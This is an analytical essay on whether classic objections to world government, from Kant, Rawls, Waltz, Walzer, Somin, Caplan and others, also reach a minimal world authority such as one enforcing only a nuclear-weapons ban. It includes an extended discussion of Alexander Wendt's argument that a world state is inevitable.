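# Minimal and Comprehensive World Authorities: Whether the Classical Objections to World Government Reach an Authority That Enforces Only a Few Rules

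## What is a world authority, and in what ways can it be minimal?

World government is the idea that all of humankind should live under a common political authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the idea from ancient Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman thought through Dante, who in the early 1300s wanted one emperor to judge quarrels between kings, to the atomic scientists who lobbied after Hiroshima for international control of atomic energy. Most defenders have wanted above all to end war, though defenders now also cite poverty, pandemics and climate change. Critics have feared a tyranny that no one could flee, endless civil war, or the loss of differences between peoples. In a 1795 essay, Immanuel Kant warned of a "soulless despotism" that would eventually collapse into anarchy.

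These critics usually describe a national government extended to the whole planet, with all its powers. In the broadest sense, though, a *world authority* is any body whose decisions bind everyone on Earth in at least one matter, such as war, carbon emissions, or a single type of weapon. An authority is *minimal* if it governs very few matters and *comprehensive* if it governs most of what states now govern. The old objections mostly concern comprehensive authorities, and it is not obvious how many of them also apply to minimal ones.

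### States, federations and singletons

The usual definition of a state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defined it as a community that successfully claims the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber deliberately left a state's purposes out of the definition because he thought only the means, force, was peculiar to states. Purposes vary a great deal among the states that meet his definition. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama notes in *State-Building* (2004) that at the start of the twentieth century the state collected under 10 percent of GDP in most developed countries, while the average continental European state now takes about half.

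A *world state* is a world authority with this monopoly. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt (2003) derives four requirements from Weber's definition. The people who control organised violence must act as a team rather than decide separately. Those subject to them must regard the arrangement as right. The state must have the exclusive right to enforce the law, and it must be able to act as a single agent. Even an alliance of every country would not meet these requirements, because its members could still refuse to help, whereas a world state would make cooperation on security compulsory.

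The requirements concern only violence. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) says that national armies could survive as subcontractors, and that the world needs no "government" if the word means a unitary body under one person whose decisions are final. He calls the result "a quite minimalist entity", since today's countries could keep control of education, taxation and culture.

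"World government" has a less settled meaning. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), some scholars mean a formal world state and others a much looser system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two definitions that differ in scope. The philosopher John Rawls, who rejected world government, meant by it "a unified political regime with the legal powers normally exercised by central governments". Richard Falk, a scholar of international law who also preferred to do without one, listed minimum features: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, disarmament of states, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some centralised leadership. Rawls's definition includes a broad set of powers, but a legislature that dealt with little besides disarmament could satisfy Falk's list. An argument against world government in Rawls's sense may therefore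 not apply to one in Falk's.

Governments can also share power between levels. Da Silva (2023), in *Federalism as an institutional doctrine*, reduces federalism to a method of allocating final decisions over subjects such as crime, healthcare and immigration. In a *federation*, such as the United States or Germany, the common government makes the final decisions on some subjects and the member units on others, and typically a constitution prevents either level from changing this division alone. In a unitary state, the central legislature can usually take back at will the powers it has given the regions. A *confederation* has a weak centre. Typically, its members may leave, can veto many decisions and never give up their powers permanently, and the centre gives orders to member governments, not directly to citizens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003),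 many scholars would call the North American states of 1776 to 1787 a confederation, and also the present European Union, although the Union has several features of a federation.

*Subsidiarity* is the rule that a matter should stay with the member units unless the centre would handle it more effectively. Its effect depends heavily on who applies it, because a centre that judges its own effectiveness will seldom conclude that the member units would do better.

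The last and most abstract of the basic terms is *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency would have at least the power to stop any internal or external threat "to its own existence and supremacy" and to exert "effective control over major features of its domain", including taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else, provided the code coordinated behaviour tightly enough. Bostrom excludes a world government confined to Earth when independent space colonies are within reach. By the same reasoning, a world court or inspectorate that a large country could safely defy is not a singleton.

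### Four senses of "minimal"

Suppose a world authority had only one rule, that nobody may possess nuclear weapons. It would have no say over trade, borders, or how countries choose their rulers. Albert Einstein proposed something similar in 1946, when he called for a world government with "the sole disposition of offensive weapons", and from 1947 the United World Federalists campaigned to turn the United Nations into a federation with powers to control armaments. Most people would call the one-rule authority minimal. It clearly is in one respect, but it might be far from minimal in three others.

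It is minimal in *scope*, meaning the number and kind of matters on which an authority makes rules. Kind matters because even a single rule can be broad. An official could interpret "Nobody may endanger the peace" broadly enough to cover newspapers, schools and the price of bread. The nuclear ban is narrow because it names a particular kind of object.

*Reach* is how far an authority must watch and intervene in people's lives to enforce its rules, however few they are. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either currently requires conspicuous industrial plants. An authority enforcing a ban on nuclear weapons might therefore post inspectors at enrichment and reprocessing sites and leave nearly everybody else alone. But if a government has hidden some old warheads, or somebody finds a way to enrich uranium in an ordinary warehouse, enforcing the same rule may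 require searches of private buildings, records of who buys what, and perhaps interviews with physicists. A change in technology can thus extend an authority's reach even if the rule stays the same and the authority did nothing to cause the change.

*Capacity* is what an authority could impose if it chose to. Fukuyama draws a similar distinction between the scope of a state, which is the range of functions it takes on, and the strength of its institutions, meaning their ability to carry out and enforce decisions. He plots these on separate axes because they can change independently. In the 1980s, New Zealand cut back what its government did and then got better at doing the rest. Russia also gave up many functions after 1989, but it became so weak that it could not collect income tax. Capacity as used here is slightly broader than Fukuyama's strength because it includes things an authority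 could do but has never tried.

An authority could enforce the nuclear ban with very different capacities, ranging from a staff of inspectors who publish their findings and rely on governments to act on them to an armed force that can defeat any country's. Einstein's version is closer to the armed force, because the authority would keep the offensive weapons itself, as the one exception to the ban. An organisation with the world's only nuclear arsenal could demand much more than compliance with a nuclear ban.

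Here, though, the authority's scope partly determines the capacity it needs. If a country with a hundred warheads refuses to give them up, inspectors can only report the refusal. The authority, or a coalition acting for it, must be able to compel that country, and whoever can do that can do many other things. Unlike a ban on some harmless object, a ban on the strongest weapons raises this problem because its targets include the most powerful governments in the world.

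This point has limits, because being able to do one task does not guarantee being able to do another. Fukuyama remarks that too many states are good at jailing journalists but cannot register a business. Similarly, an authority that could depose a government might run schools badly, though it would still have the coercive power a tyranny needs.

Finally, an authority can be minimal in its *power over its own limits*, meaning the final say on what its powers are and when they may grow. Somebody has to decide whether a stock of plutonium without a casing, or a complete set of design files, counts as a nuclear weapon, and whether to add biological weapons to the list after a bad enough scare. If the authority decides these questions itself, the fact that it enforces only one rule now does not limit what it may do later.

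German constitutional lawyers call this power *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the competence to determine one's own competences. The European Union officially lacks it. Under the *Common Provisions* of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act only within the powers its members have conferred on it, and all other powers remain with them. Grimm (2009), in *Defending Sovereign Statehood Against Transforming the Union into a State*, describes how Germany's constitutional court has read the treaties as letting the member states, rather than the Union, decide which powers to transfer. The boundary is a little softer than this suggests, because some clauses of the Lisbon Treaty allow changes in treaty law without ratification. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) gave national legislatures a special responsibility in such cases.

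Philosophers disagree about whether a world authority could lack this power and still work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks that sovereignty cannot be divided and that a world state must have the final say on which level handles which question. He argues that unless sanctions back that decision, states fall back into a state of nature. Thomas Pogge thinks ultimate authority can be dispersed, with states supreme in some areas and a world government, with its own means of law enforcement, supreme in others. If Tännsjö is right, a world state's scope stays narrow only as long as it restrains itself. Under Pogge's arrangement, other bodies can maintain the limit, but someone has to settle disputes about where it lies. For federations, John Stuart Mill proposed an umpire independent of both levels of government. Many scholars think the courts that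 do this job tend to favour the central government, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

An authority can be minimal in one of these respects and large in another. A nuclear-ban authority with a dominant army would have a tiny scope but an enormous capacity. The European Union is nearly the reverse, since its members have given it powers over many subjects, as Wendt points out, but have largely kept control of their own armed forces.

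Bostrom's singleton belongs with the authority that has the army. The two powers in the definition are abilities, so the agency must be able to tax and to allocate territory but need never do either. The definition therefore requires a large capacity but leaves scope open. Bostrom allows for a machine that would act only as a "subtle enforcer" of certain background conditions, so a singleton that enforced the nuclear ban and nothing else is conceivable. Its reach is less clear because Bostrom doesn't specify an amount of surveillance, but an agency that can prevent every threat to itself presumably has some way of detecting threats.

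Minimal and comprehensive authorities are often called "thin" and "thick", but Wendt uses these words for something other than how many matters a state governs. A world state meets Wendt's "thin" criterion if it has a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It meets a "thicker" criterion, which Wendt takes from Hegel, if its members also recognise one another as equals. Recognition can also be thin, meaning legal standing as an independent person with enforceable rights, or thick, meaning esteem of the kind people have for someone clever or virtuous. A world empire that ran every farm and school would therefore be thin in Wendt's sense if its subjects accepted its rule as right but did not count as equals, while a world state that dealt only with violence could meet the thicker criterion.

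Two questions remain open. The first is whether the tyranny, civil war or uniformity that critics of world government predict would arise only under an authority with a wide scope, or whether capacity or reach would be enough to cause them. The second is whether an authority that escapes some of the objections by having only a few rules would go on having only a few.

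## Which objections to world government depend on how much it governs?

An objection to a comprehensive world government applies to a minimal authority only if its premises are also true of the minimal one. We can test objections by comparing the two extremes of enforcing the nuclear ban. An *inspectorate* can only publish what it finds, while an *armed authority* keeps the world's only nuclear weapons and an army that could defeat any country's. Both have a single rule, so an objection that applies only to the armed authority depends on capacity, and a narrow scope will not answer it. An objection that applies to neither probably depends on a wide scope or a long reach.

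Broadly, the objections about uniformity and distant administration depend on the authority's scope, while the objections that factions would fight for control of it, that nobody could leave it and that it would have no rivals depend only on its capacity. But several critics make two arguments at once, and a narrow scope may answer only one of them.

### Kant on size and despotism

Kant warned twice that a world state could become despotic, and Fang (2024) quotes both passages in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*. In *On the Common Saying* (1793), Kant wrote that constant war should push states into a common constitution, unless such a peace threatened freedom even more by leading to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened before in states that grew too large. Two years later, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he argued that laws lose their vigour as a government's range expands,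 and that a soulless despotism, after destroying "the seed of good", finally decays into anarchy. He therefore preferred many separate states, even though he regarded their coexistence as a condition of war.

Kant's argument is roughly as follows. The more territory a government covers, the weaker its laws, so a world government, which covers the most territory possible, would have the weakest laws. Where laws are weak, rulers do as they please, and Kant meant by despotism rule by a ruler's private will. People who live under despotism for long lose the habit of governing themselves, so when the despot's power fails, nothing holds society together. Kant does not state the middle steps in this passage, but they fit the definition of despotism he gives elsewhere in the same work.

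"Range" here means territory, and every world authority covers the whole globe, however few rules it has. But distance weakens laws for practical reasons, so the nuclear-ban authority can still be better off than a comprehensive one. In Kant's day an order could take months to reach a distant province, and the ruler had to trust a governor whom nobody could supervise. Fang reports that Jürgen Habermas and Thomas Pogge attribute Kant's arguments about size to the limited historical experience of the time. Even with eighteenth-century communications, watching a limited number of enrichment plants would be easier than collecting taxes in every village. So the premise about weak laws is more or less false of the nuclear-ban authority, as long as its reach stays short.

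Scholars disagree about whether Kant was making this argument. Pauline Kleingeld thinks that Kant opposed only a world state created by violence. Arthur Ripstein reads the remark about soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism. The 1795 passage gives them some support, since Kant is comparing separate states with a "universal monarchy" that arises when one power outgrows the rest and absorbs them. Fang replies that Kant thought most states had begun in violence and still expected them to reform, so a violent beginning cannot be what makes a state despotic. The 1793 passage also concerns what an established world constitution might lead to. Fang's argument is stronger, because the reason Kant gives, that laws weaken as government expands, would apply equally to a union that everybody joined voluntarily.

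If Kleingeld or Ripstein is right, none of the four senses of "minimal" matters, because the objection is to how an authority begins, and a conqueror could impose an authority that enforces only one rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rousseau made a similar objection in 1756, arguing that only a revolution could create a European federation and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. If anything, the objection applies especially strongly to a nuclear-ban authority, since governments with nuclear weapons may refuse to give them up without a war.

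Some of Kant's followers raise an objection that applies whatever the authority's scope, but for another reason. Ulas (2021), in *Institutionalising Kant's Political Philosophy*, describes Katrin Flikschuh's argument that a state's will is inherently sovereign. On this view, nobody may force a state under a higher sovereign, and a state should not submit to one voluntarily. A coercive world authority would presumably be wrong even if it had only one rule, though the inspectorate, which coerces nobody, might be acceptable. Ulas thinks the argument fails as a full defence of a league of states once one considers asylum seekers as well as states.

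Fang's own explanation of the warning has two parts. On this reading, Kant's main hope against despotism was a public that argues about laws and openly objects to bad ones. In a world state, most decisions would be too abstract or too far away for people to notice any effect on their own lives, and few would bother to take part. Fang cites a review of research on municipalities that found less political participation in larger communities. Kant also thought rulers tolerated freedom largely because they feared war, since a country needs wealth to be strong and its people will not produce much wealth without freedom. The rulers of a world state would have no neighbours to fear, and so would lose this reason to tolerate freedom.

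The law professor Ilya Somin (2017) makes a similar point about inattention in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*. Because a single vote almost never changes an election, it makes sense for most people to spend little time studying policy, and policy for the whole world would be even harder to follow.

Somin blames voter ignorance partly on the size and complexity of modern government. Having only one rule would help with that part of the problem, since a rule about uranium is easier to keep track of than a national budget. But a vote would count for even less among several billion voters, and a narrow technical body may attract less attention than a government that sets everyone's taxes. Few people could probably name the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. A narrow scope therefore limits the harm that public inattention can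 do, provided the authority can do little beyond its task, but it does not make the public attentive.

The nuclear ban also leaves national politics alone. In Kant's theory of sovereignty, local governments have only the powers that the central government gives them, and Fang concludes that local politics could not restrain a world state. Under the nuclear ban, countries would still have powers of their own, and their parliaments and newspapers could object if the authority exceeded its powers. This safeguard is much weaker if the authority has the final say on its own limits, or has an army that lets it ignore objections.

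### Two kinds of civil war

Following Kant, John Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that a world government would be either a global despotism or "a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife", as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom and autonomy. The argument assumes that peoples want to govern themselves, that a world government would stop them, and that it would then have to crush their resistance or put up with it. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr had reached a similar conclusion earlier. He thought that the world lacked a shared sense of community, and that without one a world government could rule only by authoritarian means.

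A world government in Rawls's sense would decide on taxes, schools, courts and police for everyone, so peoples who disagreed with it would have many reasons to rebel. Under the nuclear ban, they would keep control of all of these. Niebuhr's worry is also weaker under the ban, since people who could never agree on a divorce law may still agree that nobody should be able to destroy a city.

Rawls seems to have accepted something like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he went straight on to allow international organisations, such as an ideal United Nations, to condemn unjust institutions within countries. In grave cases of human rights violations, they could impose sanctions or even intervene by force. These powers extend to every people's domestic affairs and are much broader than the inspectorate's. The philosopher Debra Satz calls the choice between the present system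 of states and an all-powerful world state a false dilemma, and Rawls's proposals lie between the two.

Part of the objection still applies to a minimal authority. A small country with a large, hostile neighbour may regard its nuclear weapons as the only thing that keeps it independent, and might fight to keep them. How hard people resist depends on what the rules cover as well as how many there are.

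Kenneth Waltz, who founded the neorealist school of international relations, feared that states would go to war for control of a world government. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that a central agency can protect states from one another only if it is very powerful. The more powerful it is, the more each state would gain by controlling it, and the more each would lose if a rival got control. States that distrust one another would therefore prepare to fight as soon as they expected such a government to form.

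In the civil war Rawls describes, peoples fight to get away from the centre, whereas in Waltz's, states fight to take it over. If the centre governs less, peoples have less reason to leave, but states still have reason to capture it if it has the strongest army. Whoever took over the armed authority would hold every nuclear weapon on Earth, however little its charter allowed it to govern. Controlling the inspectorate would be much less useful. A government could use it to hide its own violations, accuse a rival falsely or spy. Governments would therefore have reason to bribe inspectors and quarrel over appointments, but little reason to start a world war.

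A wide scope makes the authority a bigger prize, because taxes and government jobs are worth having too, but Waltz's argument doesn't depend on it. The argument also assumes that somebody could capture the whole authority. If a dozen countries had to agree before its army could move, a faction that seized the headquarters would gain much less.

### Uniformity

The political theorist Michael Walzer defends sovereign states as a way to protect distinct historical cultures. He argues that some cultures and most orthodox religions survive only if they can keep some distance from everyone else, which they could not do under the rules of a global state. He adds that people value many different things and pursue them best through many political agents. The global state he has in mind is an extreme case, with centralisation that he calls "unqualified" in *International Society* (2013), whether the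 state is a monarchy, an oligarchy or a democracy. The rulers of an empire, by contrast, distinguish between the dominant nation and the others, so they have to rule less directly.

Somin argues that a world government would have to impose the same policies on all peoples despite their differences, since otherwise there would be no point in having one. Somin adds that countries now compete for businesses and skilled workers, which discourages excessive taxes and regulations, and can copy one another's successes. A world government would end this useful competition. In a later version of the essay for the Cato Institute, Somin gives the example of a 15 percent minimum tax on multinational companies. About 140 governments had endorsed the tax, but Somin expected many of them never to pass the necessary laws, whereas a world government could have imposed it.

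These arguments apply only if a world government makes rules on matters about which peoples differ. Amish farmers, Saudi clerics and Swedish social democrats disagree about schools, marriage and taxes, and they could continue to disagree under a nuclear ban. The ban would impose the same policy on everyone, as Somin says any world government must, but hardly anyone's way of life depends on having nuclear weapons.

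A single broad rule, such as one that all children must receive the same education, could still do great damage to orthodox religions. The economist Bryan Caplan gives a more realistic example in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). A world agency responsible only for the environment, if it had enough power to meet its goals, would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because so much of the economy affects the environment.

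Even a narrow rule can cause trouble if it applies everywhere. If enforcing it required searches of private buildings, inspectors might have to enter monasteries and closed religious settlements. A community that survives by keeping outsiders away would then suffer from a rule it never wanted to break.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Kokaz disputes the view that a larger world authority would be worse for pluralism. Kokaz thinks that global capitalism is already eroding local communities and that protecting them requires a powerful global state. If Kokaz is right, an authority that bans nuclear weapons but leaves markets alone would fail to protect local cultures, even though it wouldn't harm them itself.

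### No exit and no outside world

Somin sees people's ability to leave as the great advantage of having many countries. Emigration has rescued millions from oppressive governments. It also gives individuals more control than voting does, because migrants actually decide which government they live under. If a world government became corrupt or oppressive, people would have nowhere else to go. Somin admits that a world government might make it easier to move between countries by opening their borders, but doubts that it would, since many existing governments restrict movement within their own territory.

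One of Somin's two complaints is that people could not escape rules they dislike. Under the nuclear ban, this is a small loss. Someone who hates French taxes could still move to Switzerland, and only people who want to build nuclear weapons would have nowhere to go. The ban has to apply everywhere because it would be useless if people could escape it by moving.

The other objection is that people could not escape if the authority abused its power. Limiting the authority to a few rules does little to answer this, because the possibility of leaving protects people against what a government may do later. The armed authority could do a great deal of harm, whereas the inspectorate could at worst publish lies. Republican political theorists would say that living at the mercy of the armed authority is already a loss of freedom, even if it never uses its power.

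Somin applies the point to nuclear weapons in the Cato Institute version. Governments have avoided using them since 1945 largely for fear of retaliation. An authority with the only nuclear arsenal would not face that threat, and a tyrannical one might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others. This is a direct objection to Einstein's proposal. An authority that dismantled every warhead would avoid the objection, but would still need strong conventional forces to stop a country that cheated.

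Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of falling to dictatorship in any given year, and says that this comes to 37 percent over a century. But 37 percent is roughly the chance of avoiding dictatorship for a hundred years (0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance of a dictatorship is about 63 percent, so the mistake weakens Somin's own case. The result depends almost entirely on the annual figure, which is only an illustration. At 0.1 percent a year, the risk over a century would be just under 10 percent. Somin thinks the true annual figure could well exceed 1 percent, because most people in the world have little or no experience of stable democracy. But it might fall over time if democracies become sturdier with age.

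Caplan's chapter gives a reason to think a world dictatorship would last. It concerns totalitarian regimes, which try to remake human beings and control almost every part of life. The main ones of the twentieth century were short-lived, and Caplan asks whether that was luck. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure even while millions starved. Change came with new leaders such as Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev, who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

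Caplan thinks these successors lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can try to shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from other countries and eventually becomes weak enough for them to overthrow. A totalitarian world government would have no rival countries, so it could stagnate in safety, and its future leaders would have no direct evidence that people could live any better.

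The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits. There were few totalitarian regimes, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as basically one case because the events were closely connected. Caplan also notes that ordinary dictatorships, which control less of life, have often lasted a long time with freer countries next door. The example of freer countries may therefore seriously threaten only the most extreme regimes.

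A totalitarian world government would be free of two dangers, outside rivals and outside examples, but an authority can escape one without escaping the other. The armed nuclear-ban authority would have no rivals, since no country could defeat it. It also would not need a free economy to keep up with its neighbours, which on Fang's reading is the restraint Kant had in mind. But there would still be outside examples, because Denmark and North Korea would keep their very different governments and anyone could compare them.

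Caplan's remarks on George Orwell's *1984* are a reason to distinguish a world authority's lack of rivals from its scope. In the novel, three totalitarian superstates are permanently at war. Caplan thinks such a world could be stable despite the rivalry, because none of the three would make the others look bad. A breakaway country that liberalised would threaten that stability. The regimes are therefore safe because every society is equally miserable, not because they lack rivals. A world authority would need a wide scope to make every society alike.

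An armed authority with one rule could abolish the examples later, but to do so it would have to take over the running of every country, and many of its officials would have grown up with elections and a free press. These obstacles would probably slow a slide into totalitarianism. They would do less to stop a general who wanted only obedience and tribute and did not care how countries ran their domestic affairs.

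Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic also responds to Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government will begin democratically but has at least a modest chance of decaying, and that no free countries would then be left outside it. On Econlib in 2008, he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He presents this as guesswork, and it covers every route to such a government, so it is not an estimate of the danger from a minimal authority.

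### Sorting the objections

The table applies each argument to both versions of the nuclear-ban authority. Critics who make two arguments have two rows.

| Objection | Premise it depends on | Applies to the inspectorate? | Applies to the armed authority? | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant: laws weaken with distance | The centre administers many matters or watches many people | No | No, unless its reach grows | Narrow scope and short reach |
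| Kant, as Kleingeld and Ripstein read the warning | The authority arises from conquest or colonialism | Only if a conqueror imposes it | Only if a conqueror imposes it | A peaceful origin; none of the four senses helps |
| Fang's Kant and Somin: an inattentive public | People ignore a body that could harm them | Slightly | Yes | Small capacity |
| Rawls: peoples rebel | The authority takes away self-government | Hardly | Only where people think they need nuclear weapons to stay free | Narrow scope |
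| Waltz: states fight for control | Control brings great power, and one side can seize it | No | Yes | Small capacity |
| Walzer: lost pluralism | The rules or their enforcement affect matters on which cultures differ | No, unless inspectors must enter closed communities | No, unless inspectors must enter closed communities | Narrow scope and short reach |
| Somin: nobody can escape the rules | People have good reason to want to escape them | Hardly | Hardly | Narrow scope |
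| Somin: nobody can escape abuse | The authority is able to oppress people | No | Yes | Small capacity |
| Caplan: no outside examples | No freer society exists anywhere | No | Not at first | Narrow scope |
| Caplan and Fang's Kant: no outside rivals | Nobody can defeat or outcompete the authority | No | Yes | Small capacity |

The column for the armed authority assumes that a body enforcing only one rule could stay armed, which is open to dispute. If it had no power to tax, it would depend on countries for money, recruits and spare parts, and they could withhold these if it misbehaved. Its narrow scope would then limit its capacity, and the objections of Waltz and Somin would be much weaker. This reply works fairly well for an army, which needs pay every month, but less well for a nuclear arsenal, because a small staff could maintain one for some years and use it to demand money.

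The row on Walzer implies that great capacity leaves differences between peoples intact, which one could also doubt. A tyrant who captured the armed authority could threaten any country on Earth, but would have no schools, tax offices or local police. The tyrant would have to give orders to national governments, much as Walzer's emperors rule indirectly, and could leave many local customs alone. Capacity is enough for this kind of tyranny, but making everyone live alike requires administrators in every town, and so a much wider scope.

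An authority's power to change its own limits hardly appears in the last column, because restricting that power defeats none of these objections by itself. An inspectorate could not oppress anyone even if it had the right to rewrite its own charter, and an armed authority without that right could take it by force. The restriction matters most for bodies in between, which are strong enough to do harm but too weak to ignore the countries and courts that hold them to their charter. It also matters for every entry that depends on a narrow scope, because an authority that can add to its own rules may not stay narrow. Somin expects constitutional limits to give way in a crisis, and points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained a great deal of power over time.

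## Is a world state that controls only violence safe from despotism?

Alexander Wendt's world state closely resembles the armed nuclear-ban authority. It would govern only organised violence, but nobody could lawfully use force against its decisions. Wendt answers Kant's warning about despotism twice, in the 2003 article and in a 2014 lecture at Hiram College, published in 2015. Most of his answers do not depend on how little the state governs. The main one depends on whether the state treats everyone as an equal, and a state that guaranteed equal treatment everywhere would probably have to govern much more than violence.

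### Why Wendt expects a world state

In the 2003 article, Wendt mainly predicts a world state rather than recommending one. Part of the prediction is that countries that distrust one another arm themselves and keep inventing more destructive weapons, because a technical lead can win wars. Thomas Hobbes had argued that individuals need a common ruler because even the weak can kill the strong, but that states can do without one because they are harder to kill. Wendt adopts Daniel Deudney's reply that nuclear missiles have made states as easy to kill as people.

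Wendt does not think this is enough to produce a world state. Nuclear powers can deter one another, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty. And even if everyone would be better off under a common ruler, nobody can safely submit to one until it exists and can protect them.

The rest of the prediction comes from Hegel. People and groups want *recognition*, meaning that others accept that they have a standing that limits how they may be treated, and they will sometimes die for it. A master can force a slave to show respect, but respect from someone the master considers worthless is worth little to him, and the coercion takes a lot of effort and resources. Wendt concludes that unequal orders are unstable in the long run.

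He then describes five stages. In the first, states treat one another as enemies and accept no limits on what they may do. This exhausts them, so in the second they recognise one another's sovereignty, as European states did in 1648, but still fight limited wars. Citizens tire of dying in these wars, and in the third stage states settle disputes peacefully. No state yet has to help the victim of an aggressive government, so in the fourth stage states promise to defend one another. But a member could still leave, rearm and attack. As long as states keep the right to kill foreigners, foreigners depend on their goodwill. The fifth stage is a world state, which makes recognition enforceable.

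Great powers have the most to lose and would hold out longest. Wendt expects the spread of destructive weapons to small countries and armed groups to make holding out too dangerous. He thinks the world may skip stages or fall back but will eventually form a world state. In the lecture, he guesses that this will take 100 or 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the figure. As evidence of a trend, he cites an estimate that the world once had 600,000 independent political communities, mostly tribes, and now has fewer than 200.

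### What countries would keep

Wendt describes a world state that would leave culture, the economy and local politics to countries. Countries could also keep their armies and carry out operations for the world state, roughly as members do for NATO. Wide public deliberation could replace a single leader. He says the European Union would be a world state if it completed its integration and then covered the globe.

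In the lecture, Wendt adds that a world state that controls only violence would not need the gigantic bureaucracy of today's states. His slogan is roughly that no country may use force without authorisation from the United Nations.

Local autonomy is a good answer to Walzer's worry about uniformity, and it removes many of the reasons Rawls gave for rebellion. National armies answer the objections about capacity only if they may refuse the centre's orders, since otherwise a tyrant at the centre could use them despite having no troops of its own. But if the Brazilian army, for example, may refuse an order, the arrangement is closer to an alliance than to a state, because Wendt also requires that those who control organised violence act as a team and that the centre can enforce its decisions.

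Wendt compares the national armies to the National Guard units of the American states. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the Guard to keep nine black students out of a white school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the same Guard and also sent in the regular army. Most people are now glad he won, but the case shows how little local forces restrain a centre that may lawfully take them over. National armies might still restrain a world state unlawfully, because Brazilian soldiers might disobey its order to fire on Brazilians. That would be a real protection, but only because the world state did not fully monopolize force in practice.

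### Would a despotic world state collapse?

Wendt concedes that a world state with only a legitimate monopoly of force "could be despotic". To be legitimate, it needs its subjects to accept it as right, but in a draft from January 2003, Wendt says that people have at times accepted monarchies, communist states and even charismatic dictatorships. He calls a state with such a monopoly *Weberian*, and one that also recognises all its members as equals *Hegelian*. The slave-holding American Confederacy was Weberian but not Hegelian.

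Wendt replies that such an empire would not last, because the people it failed to recognise would go on struggling. If the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, he argues, either the conquered peoples would have revolted and broken up the empire, or the conquerors would have come to recognise them and so turned it into a stable world state.

Kant could have agreed with much of this. He too expected the despotism to decay into anarchy, and he meant that as part of the warning. Wendt is asking whether a world state would be the final stage of political development, so it is enough for his argument that despotic ones eventually break down. Anyone who might have to live under one would also want to know how long it would last and how many people would die bringing it down.

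Wendt does not say how long this would take, and he gives reasons why it could take a very long time. Unequal orders have survived for long periods because people feared death, took their low position for granted, or could not organise a revolt. He claims only that the desire for recognition undermines such orders in the long run, so no length of survival would clearly contradict him.

Wendt's best historical evidence is the end of the colonial empires. He points out that in 1945 most people lived in empires that did not recognise them as full subjects, and that they eventually won self-determination. But those empires had rivals. Two world wars had exhausted Britain and France, and many independence movements got weapons, money or refuge from other countries. The subjects of a world empire could not count on any of this, so the colonial record probably understates how durable such an empire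 would be. An authority that could detect and suppress every revolt would be even harder to bring down.

The reply also assumes that history has a fixed direction. The political scientist Vaughn Shannon disputes this in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005). Wendt helped found constructivism, a school which holds that states' identities and interests come from their dealings with one another and can therefore change. Shannon thinks a theory with an inevitable outcome leaves no room for choice. Shannon also argues that Wendt's focus on inevitability distracts from debate about what could make a world state possible.

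Wendt had partly anticipated this in the draft, where he says that people choose the path and the pace, and only the destination is fixed. In the exchange between Shannon and Wendt (2005), he adds that thinking about a final destination makes people aware that their daily actions help or hinder it, and gives them hope and the belief that collectives, like individuals, can decide their own fate. These may be good reasons to want the theory to be true, but they are not evidence for it. If Shannon is right, a despotic world state might be overthrown or might reform, but neither is guaranteed.

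### Consent, India and Iraq

In the lecture, Wendt says that the charge of despotism is "more often asserted and feared than argued for", and offers three more replies. One is that a world state will not come about by conquest, because if even the United States could not conquer the world, it is doubtful that anyone else could. A world state would instead grow gradually and voluntarily, as the European Union has, and countries would insist on checks and balances before joining.

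This would satisfy readers of Kant who think he opposed only a world state founded on violence. Governments also usually demand safeguards before they hand over power. But the lecture assumes that liberal democracy will already have spread to every country. If it had not, dictators would demand safeguards mainly for themselves. In the 2003 article, Wendt left open whether the members had to be democracies, and allowed that a conqueror who recognised the conquered as equals could found a stable world state.

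Consent at the beginning also does little for people born later. Members can leave the European Union, as Britain did, but a world state could prevent secession, and Wendt counts this as one source of its stability. Preventing secession is a large part of the reason for having a world state, since the fourth stage fails partly because a member can leave and rearm. In the draft, Wendt gives secessionism as an example of what a world state would treat as crime, not politics. The published article keeps the general claim but omits the example. He admits that force alone could not hold people for ever once they no longer felt recognised, but this is another appeal to the long run.

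The second reply concerns size. India has long been a democracy, with more than a billion people who speak hundreds of languages, so Wendt sees no reason why a world state could not be one. This is a good answer to the claim that democracy is impossible on that scale, but it does not show that democracy is likely, since China is about as large and is not a democracy. Indian governments have also fought separatists in Nagaland, Punjab and Kashmir, so even a democracy may treat people harshly when they want to leave.

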